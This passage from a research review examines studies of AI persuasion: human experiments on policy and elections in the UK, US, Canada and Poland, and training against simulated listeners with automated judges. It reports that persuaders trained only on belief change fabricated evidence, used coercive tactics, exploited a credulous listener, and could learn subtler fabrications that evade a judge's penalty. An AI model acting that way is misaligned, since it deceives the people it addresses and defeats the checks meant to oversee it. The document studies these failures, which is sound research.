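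The change of issues is an obvious possible explanation. For instance, GPT-4o may have known the facts about those ten prominent issues especially well. But the experiments also took place at different times, so the change in results may have the same cause as the later change. In either case, a plot of only the ten issues would have been misleading about how much more accurate GPT-4o was on the larger set.

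Results on persuasion have been more consistent. In the three rounds with the larger issue set, participants who got the information prompt ended up 2.7, 2.1 and 2.8 points closer to the model's position than those who got the basic prompt, although each round used a different group of models.

### Elections in the United States, Canada and Poland

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested models that argued for candidates in real elections. Each participant talked with a model that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the United States, Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre in Canada, and Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki in Poland. The American conversations focused on either policy or personality. In Canada and Poland, the researchers also told some models to avoid facts and evidence.

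The table shows how many more participants said they would vote for a candidate after talking with a model that supported that candidate than after talking with one that supported the opponent. The Canadian and Polish figures are for models without special restrictions.

| Country | Candidate | Difference in vote intention (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris | 3.1 (1.8 to 4.4) |
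| United States | Trump | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) |
| Canada | Carney | 8.4 (5.1 to 11.8) |
| Canada | Poilievre | 9.8 (6.7 to 12.9) |
| Poland | Trzaskowski | 9.5 (4.5 to 14.4) |
| Poland | Nawrocki | 6.3 (2.2 to 10.3) |

These numbers aren't directly comparable with the UK results. They measure the proportion of people choosing a candidate instead of average attitudes, and they compare two models arguing for opposite sides, so each difference combines persuasion toward a candidate with persuasion away from that candidate. Lin and colleagues also describe the American analysis of vote choice as exploratory.

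The elections show how much an effect can vary with the topic. The effects for Harris, Carney and Trzaskowski average 7.0 percentage points, and each is clearly above zero. But if we treat the three elections as a sample of elections in general, the 95% interval for the average runs from about −1.6 to 15.6. More participants would make the estimate for each election more precise but would do little to narrow this interval, because there are only three elections.

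Effects on turnout intentions also varied by country. In the United States, both candidates' supporters were about 2 points more likely to say they would vote when the model supported their candidate than when it supported the opponent. In Canada, Lin and colleagues found no significant difference for either candidate's supporters. In Poland, they found one for Trzaskowski's supporters but not for Nawrocki's.

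### Accuracy and facts in the election experiments

According to press releases on the study published by Nature Asia (2025), models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Vargiu and Nai (2025) discuss these experiments and the UK ones in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. In a passage quoted by Nature Asia, they suggest that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what models "know", spreading errors unevenly even when the models are explicitly told to be truthful.

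The less accurate side wasn't consistently more persuasive. Of the three right-wing candidates, only Poilievre had a larger estimated effect than his opponent, and the intervals overlap in every country. These results don't support the idea that a side gains votes by being less accurate, but they don't test whether false claims persuade as well as true ones, because the candidates differed in many other ways. The subheading of Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes AIs as equally persuasive "when they're telling the truth or lying". That is too strong as a general conclusion, because requiring accuracy made GPT-4o much worse at promoting conspiracy theories.

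If accuracy depends on the side a model argues for, the political balance of an issue set affects the accuracy share. In the UK set, 49% of the positions lean toward Labour, 31% toward the Conservatives and 20% toward neither. Suppose models had an accuracy share of 85% for positions leaning toward Labour, 75% for those leaning toward the Conservatives and 80% for the rest. The average over this set would be 80.9%, compared with 80% for a balanced one. The imbalance would therefore have little effect on the average, and even less on comparisons between conditions that share the same issues. However, the accuracy share would be 10 points higher in a study of only left-wing positions than in a study of only right-wing ones.

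In Canada, telling models to avoid facts reduced their effect on voting for Poilievre by 6.9 percentage points (2.9 to 11.0), about 70% of the original effect. It did not significantly reduce the effect for Carney, or for either candidate in Poland. The Poilievre result fits the UK finding that information drives much of a model's persuasiveness. The other three results don't clearly support that finding, but they don't contradict it either, because a yes-or-no measure of vote choice can easily miss a moderate change.

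A model instructed to avoid facts makes few checkable claims. Its accuracy rate would be based on the unusual conversations in which it made some anyway, so the instruction is more useful for studying why models persuade than for adding a point to a persuasion-accuracy frontier.

The election experiments aren't a fully independent confirmation of the UK results because the two research teams had some authors in common, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*. Participants in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia reports, whereas the models in the UK experiments had instructions not to reveal that goal.

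### Making studies comparable

Three changes to how researchers design these studies would remove much of the uncertainty about whether a frontier holds up.

A shared topic set would let researchers test new models on the same positions as old ones. If a new condition scored higher on both persuasion and accuracy, easier topics couldn't be the reason. The set would need many topics that differ in how much true evidence supports them, and researchers would need to publish results for groups of topics as well as the average. A shared set could still be unrepresentative. If every study used the same ten issues, they could all repeat the same unusual result. Developers might also train models on the shared positions, so researchers should keep some of them private.

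Repeating the same combinations of model and prompt in every study shows how far scores drift when these reference conditions haven't changed. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 happened to serve as reference conditions in the second and third UK experiments. Without reward-model selection, the share of inaccurate claims fell between the two experiments by 45% for GPT-4o and 37% for GPT-4.5. GPT-3.5 appeared only in the second, with an accuracy share of 82.7%. If its share of inaccurate claims had fallen by a similar proportion, its accuracy share in the third would have been between about 89% and 90.5%. But the earlier comparison between GPT-4o and Llama shows that models don't always shift together, so a study needs several reference conditions from different developers. Models that researchers can store and run themselves are a safer choice because companies withdraw old models.

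A frozen checker is a fact-checking model that stays the same for every study. If the checker searches the web, researchers would also have to save the pages it used, because the same model can reach a different verdict when its search results change. Freezing the checker prevents its ratings from drifting but doesn't correct its errors, so a checker that is too harsh on obscure statistics will be too harsh in every study. It will also become outdated as models make claims about events that happened after its evidence was saved.

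For the UK experiments, an easy way to find out whether the checker was responsible for the rise in accuracy would be to rate a sample of old claims again. Researchers could take 1,000 random claims from each of the two experiments, all made by GPT-4.5 with the information prompt, mix them together and have one version of the checker rate them all within a few days. The difference between the two accuracy shares would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a shift of 16 points would be easy to detect. If the difference disappeared, the likely cause would be the checker or its search results, but if it remained, the claims themselves must have changed. Hackenburg and colleagues are in the best position to run this test because they have published their aggregated data and code but not the conversations, to protect participants' privacy.

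## Frontiers drawn with simulated listeners and automated judges

Each condition in the UK experiments needed hundreds or thousands of participants. Few researchers could afford to recruit that many people for dozens of training methods, each tested at several stages of training. A cheaper option is a simulated listener, a language model that plays the person being persuaded. A frontier can then have as many points as the computing budget allows.

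### How the loop works

1. The persuader, a language model, sends a message arguing for a position.
2. The listener replies and reports how strongly it now believes the position, for example as a probability.
3. After a few rounds, the researchers subtract the listener's starting belief from its final belief to get a persuasion score.
4. A judge, usually also a language model, reads the conversation and flags false claims or other unacceptable tactics.

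Running these steps over many conversations gives one point on a plot. In reinforcement learning, the researchers also turn the scores into a reward, train the persuader on it and repeat the steps. Testing the persuader at several stages of training gives a series of points.

Language models produce both scores. The persuasion score is wrong if the simulated listener reacts in ways people wouldn't, and the accuracy score is wrong if the judge misses falsehoods. Training on these scores can make the errors larger, because it rewards any message that scores well, even by mistake.

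### Persuasion scores without accuracy

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) measured persuasion with a simulated listener but no judge of truthfulness. The listener rated its support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after persuasion, and the persuader's gain was the change in rating. The claims came from four existing collections of arguments and debates. With Llama 3.1 8B as the listener, DeepSeek-R1 gained an average of 0.23 points in one round and 1.27 in three. Because the scale spans six points, 1.27 equals about 21 points on a 0–100 scale.

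Cheng and You also used reinforcement learning to make a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, more persuasive to the Llama 3.1 8B listener. They then tested it on two listeners it hadn't trained with. The table shows average gains over three rounds.

| Persuader | Llama 3.1 8B listener | Mistral 7B listener | Qwen2.5 7B listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, before training | 0.21 | 1.34 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, after training | 0.38 | 1.67 | 0.86 |
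| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.27 | 1.81 | 1.06 |

The persuaders ranked in the same order with all three listeners, so the gains from training weren't merely due to a quirk of one listener. The size of the gains is much less reliable. The untrained 3B model moved the Mistral listener further than DeepSeek-R1 moved the Llama one, and DeepSeek-R1's lead over the untrained model ranged from 0.26 to 1.06 points across listeners.

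The study has no accuracy score, so it can't show a trade-off. In one published conversation, DeepSeek-R1 cited a 2017 University of Washington study of sentencing and a German school program that had reduced "bullying stigma" by 40%. The scores did not depend on whether either existed.

### A courtroom game with a fixed list of evidence

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (October 2026) added a judge. Its games came from *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which built them from records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Each game lists the evidence from one trial. The persuader plays the prosecutor and chooses what to present, and the listener estimates how likely the defendant is to be guilty. A judge can check every claim against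 the list, which is much easier than checking political claims against the whole internet.

The researchers used 1,121 games for training and 100 for testing. The main persuaders were Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, served as both listener and judge. Each game had three rounds. A neutral listener started with a 0.5 probability of guilt, and a "stubborn" one started at 0.1 with instructions to discount weak or merely rhetorical arguments. The reward was the listener's final probability minus its starting one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The largest possible belief change against the stubborn listener was therefore 0.9.

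The judge looked for 11 misaligned strategies. Four distort information, for example by inventing evidence or misrepresenting a real item on the list. The other seven are coercive, such as making threats or dictating what the listener should believe. The main alignment score was the number of different misaligned strategies used in a game, so six fabrications count as one strategy. The judge also counted fabricated claims. Neither count measures the share of claims that were accurate.

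### What rewarding belief change alone did

Over 100 training steps against the stubborn listener, the average belief change rose close to the maximum, from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B model. Misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25%. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six, even though the persuader had instructions to be honest about what it presented.

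The models fabricated more when the listener was harder to persuade. By the end of training, the 4B model invented evidence in 73% of games against the neutral listener and in nearly all games against the stubborn one. Fabrication also increased in two settings the models hadn't trained on, where they played a house seller and a nutritionist.

To see which strategies the reward favored, the researchers analyzed 8,800 games, adjusting for differences between trials, models and prompts. The strategies most strongly associated with belief change included misrepresentation, false information and dictating the listener's belief, but also some acceptable ones, such as logical appeals. Training could therefore converge on whichever of these strategies the model found most easily. These correlations don't prove that adding a fabrication to a given argument would have made it more persuasive.

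### Which changes improved both scores

The researchers tried four remedies:

- **Guidance:** the prompt listed 31 allowed strategies and the 11 forbidden ones.
- **Clean examples:** before reinforcement learning, the model trained on conversations in which the judge had found no misaligned strategies. Either the model itself or GPT-5.4-mini had written the persuader's side.
- **Penalty:** each misaligned strategy that the judge flagged reduced the reward by 0.3.
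- **Detection training:** the model learned to recognize fabricated claims.

Guidance and clean examples reduced misaligned strategies at first, but most of the benefit disappeared when the reward again depended only on belief change. Detection training made the models almost perfect at recognizing fabrications, but they still used about as many misaligned strategies as before.

The penalty had a more lasting effect. The table shows changes against the stubborn listener.

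| Training | 4B: belief change | 4B: misaligned strategies | 8B: belief change | 8B: misaligned strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief change only, 100 steps | +76% | over +25% | +132% | over +25% |
| Guidance and penalty, 200 steps | +27% | −57% | +26% | −55% |
| Guidance, GPT-5.4-mini examples and penalty, 200 steps | +31% | −72% | +49% | −61% |

The percentages appear to compare each model with itself before reinforcement learning. They can't be relative to the model trained on belief change alone, because a belief change 27% above 0.86 would exceed the maximum of 0.9.

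On this reading, both penalized versions of each model persuade more and use fewer misaligned strategies than the same model did before persuasion training. But they don't beat the model trained on belief change alone on both measures. If the 4B model with all three remedies started near 0.49, it finished at about 0.64, well short of 0.86. The trained models therefore still show a trade-off between persuading more and using fewer misaligned strategies.

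Combining guidance and the penalty with the GPT-5.4-mini examples left fewer misaligned strategies than using guidance and the penalty alone. Whether the combination was also more persuasive depends on its initial belief change, which would have to be at least 97% of that of the version without examples for the 4B model, and at least 85% for the 8B model. The study concludes that the combination gave the best trade-off, comparable to those of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. Tests with a 14-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern.

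The penalty is limited as a measure of truthfulness because it was the same for one fabricated claim as for six, so it did not discourage the persuader from inventing more evidence after the first fabrication. This may be partly why distortive strategies fell less than coercive ones. It also means that false claims could have fallen by much less than the 72% fall in misaligned strategies.

### Whether simulated listeners react like people

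How far a listener moves depends on how it weighs evidence. Cheng, Shen and colleagues simulated several kinds of listener, including one based on a formula from behavioral economics called Grether's model:

posterior odds = (prior odds)^*α* × (likelihood ratio)^*β*

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if the defendant is innocent. When *α* and *β* are both 1, the listener follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. Suppose a listener starts at 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9, and hears evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9. Its belief rises to 0.5 under Bayes' rule, to 0.25 if it underweights the evidence (*β* = 0.5), and to 0.75 if it underweights its starting belief (*α* = 0.5). Because the score is the rise in belief, the same argument scores 0.40, 0.15 or 0.65 depending on the listener.

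To compare the simulations with real decisions, Cheng and colleagues estimated *α* and *β* from verdicts in 446 court sessions. The stronger language models matched the verdicts roughly 5% to 9% better when given instructions based on these values than when given a description of the judge's persona. This is some evidence that the simulations are realistic, but a verdict doesn't show how far a different speech by the prosecutor would have moved the court.

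*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated listeners with people more directly. Participants talked with GPT-5 and rated their belief in a proposition after each of its messages. About half barely changed their ratings, while the rest changed them a lot early on and then drifted partway back. The researchers also simulated the listener in several ways, including with an ordinary language model and a network of related beliefs updated by a fixed rule.

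One test used a persuader that only repeated that a proposition was true or false. On a scale from 0 to 1, repeated assertion moved the beliefs of the simulated listener, an ordinary language model, 0.076 further on average than GPT-5's arguments did. In one conversation about internet censorship, it moved the listener's belief from 0.03 to 0.92, while GPT-5 left it at 0.03. When Moore and colleagues ranked six persuaders, repeated assertion came second with the ordinary listener, ahead of four advanced models, and last with the belief network. A frontier drawn with the ordinary listener could therefore include a condition that would persuade very few people.

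The ordinary listener did better when the persuader made real arguments. Moore and colleagues tested how well each simulation predicted the beliefs of someone with similar starting views, using 76 people's responses on one proposition. The average error was 0.145 for the ordinary language model, 0.143 for the belief network and 0.151 for predictions based on other people. These differences are too small to rank the methods. A simulation could also score well on this test by always giving the average human response, without reacting to arguments as any individual does.

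Human raters in Cheng and You's study provide weaker support. Forty-five people read conversations and judged whether the listener had changed its mind in a reasonable direction. They said it had in 77% to 85% of cases, depending on the round. They were rating the listener's plausibility, so their answers don't show whether the same messages would have changed their own minds. Cheng and You also note that earlier work at Anthropic found that models' scores for persuasiveness correlated poorly with human judgments.

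A simulated listener's stated beliefs may not predict its behavior. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) measured a stated-belief shift of 72.7% for GPT-5 when the persuader used relevant facts, and 65.7% when it used empathy. Changes in behavior depended little on the persuasion technique.

### Exploiting the listener

A simulated listener can be fairly realistic for ordinary arguments and still fail when training produces unusual ones. The courtroom study shows signs of this. In one published game, the trained 4B model wrote that the evidence raised the probability of guilt above 90%. The listener's task was to estimate that probability, so the persuader was in effect suggesting the answer. The model also cited surveillance video from a pub, although the court records end in 1913. A human juror would probably have become suspicious. The listener's final belief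 averaged 0.96 across the test games, so mistakes like this can't have made the persuader much less effective.

Fabrication was especially effective because the listener's instructions stated that the prosecutor might leave evidence out but that any evidence it presented was always true. The listener also couldn't see the full list, so it had little basis for rejecting an invented item. People in the UK and American experiments could rarely check claims either, but nobody had assured them that every claim was true. This difference could explain why fabrication was associated with more persuasion here, while telling Llama to fabricate gave no detectable advantage with people in the UK.

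Such large belief changes also call for caution on theoretical grounds. Cheng and You's framework assumes Bayes plausibility, which means that a listener's final beliefs must average to its starting belief. If one defendant in ten is guilty and the listener knows how the prosecutor selects evidence, its belief will rise in some cases and fall in others, but the average will stay at 0.1. An average of 0.96 means either that 0.1 was far too low for these trials or that the listener didn't allow for the prosecutor's tactics. In the second case, the score partly measures the listener's credulity.

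Training against a variety of listeners might help, because it makes a persuader less likely to depend on one listener's quirks. Cheng and colleagues found that persuaders trained against listeners with different updating rules produced 2.5% to 12% more belief change than those trained only against Bayesian ones, even when the listener was GPT-5-mini. Such training would not remove a weakness common to all language models.

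### Exploiting the judge

A penalty encourages the persuader to avoid whatever the judge can detect. Suppose that before training, 60 of 100 games contain an obvious fabrication and another 20 contain a subtle one. The judge catches 90% of the obvious ones and 40% of the subtle ones, so it flags 62 games. After training, 10 games contain an obvious fabrication and 50 contain a subtle one, so the judge flags 29. The number of flagged games has fallen by more than half, but the number that contain a fabrication has fallen only from 80 to 60.

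Doctoral students in computer science checked the judge in the courtroom study by reviewing its verdicts on 30 games. They agreed with 95% of the verdicts, and Cohen's kappa was 0.81, which is strong agreement on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. But the students saw the judge's answers before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree. Two of the four model versions in the sample had trained with the penalty, but only for 100 steps, while the best results came after 200. The sample also included no models trained on belief change alone, so it doesn't confirm the count of more than six fabrications per game.

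### Shared model families

The persuaders, listener and judge all came from Alibaba's Qwen family. A Qwen listener might find arguments in a familiar style more convincing, and a Qwen judge might be lenient toward Qwen models, as the GPT-4o fact-checker might have been toward GPT-4o. Using one model as both listener and judge also means that a single error can make a condition look better on both measures. If that model wrongly accepts a distortion of the evidence as fair, the persuader gets credit for changing the listener's belief and avoids the penalty.

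When the researchers replaced the listener with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the frontiers had a similar shape, and combining guidance, GPT-5.4-mini examples and the penalty still gave the best trade-off. The results therefore don't depend only on a preference that Qwen models share. The researchers don't report replacing the judge, so their comparison of Qwen models with GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 could still favor one family. They could test this without running new games by having a second judge from another developer score the saved conversations.

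### Testing simulated improvements on people

The courtroom results show that changing the reward can produce a model that beats its starting point on both measures, at least with these simulated listeners and this judge. Each trained model might also do better with people, but that would have to be tested. Its simulated belief change can't be plotted on the same axis as people's attitude changes on UK policies, and its effect on people could be larger, smaller or zero.

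The trained models could even rank differently in persuasiveness with human listeners. If people react badly to pressure and implausible evidence, the penalized model might persuade them more than the model trained on belief change alone. The penalized model would then dominate the other, and the trade-off seen in simulation would disappear. If people are as credulous as the simulated listener, the trade-off would remain.

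To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to talk with the original model, the one trained on belief change alone, or the one with all three remedies, and have human fact-checkers rate a random sample of claims from each. If attitudes vary about as much as they did in the UK experiments, about 560 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference in persuasion between two of the models. The UK researchers did something similar when they tested reward-model selection on new participants.
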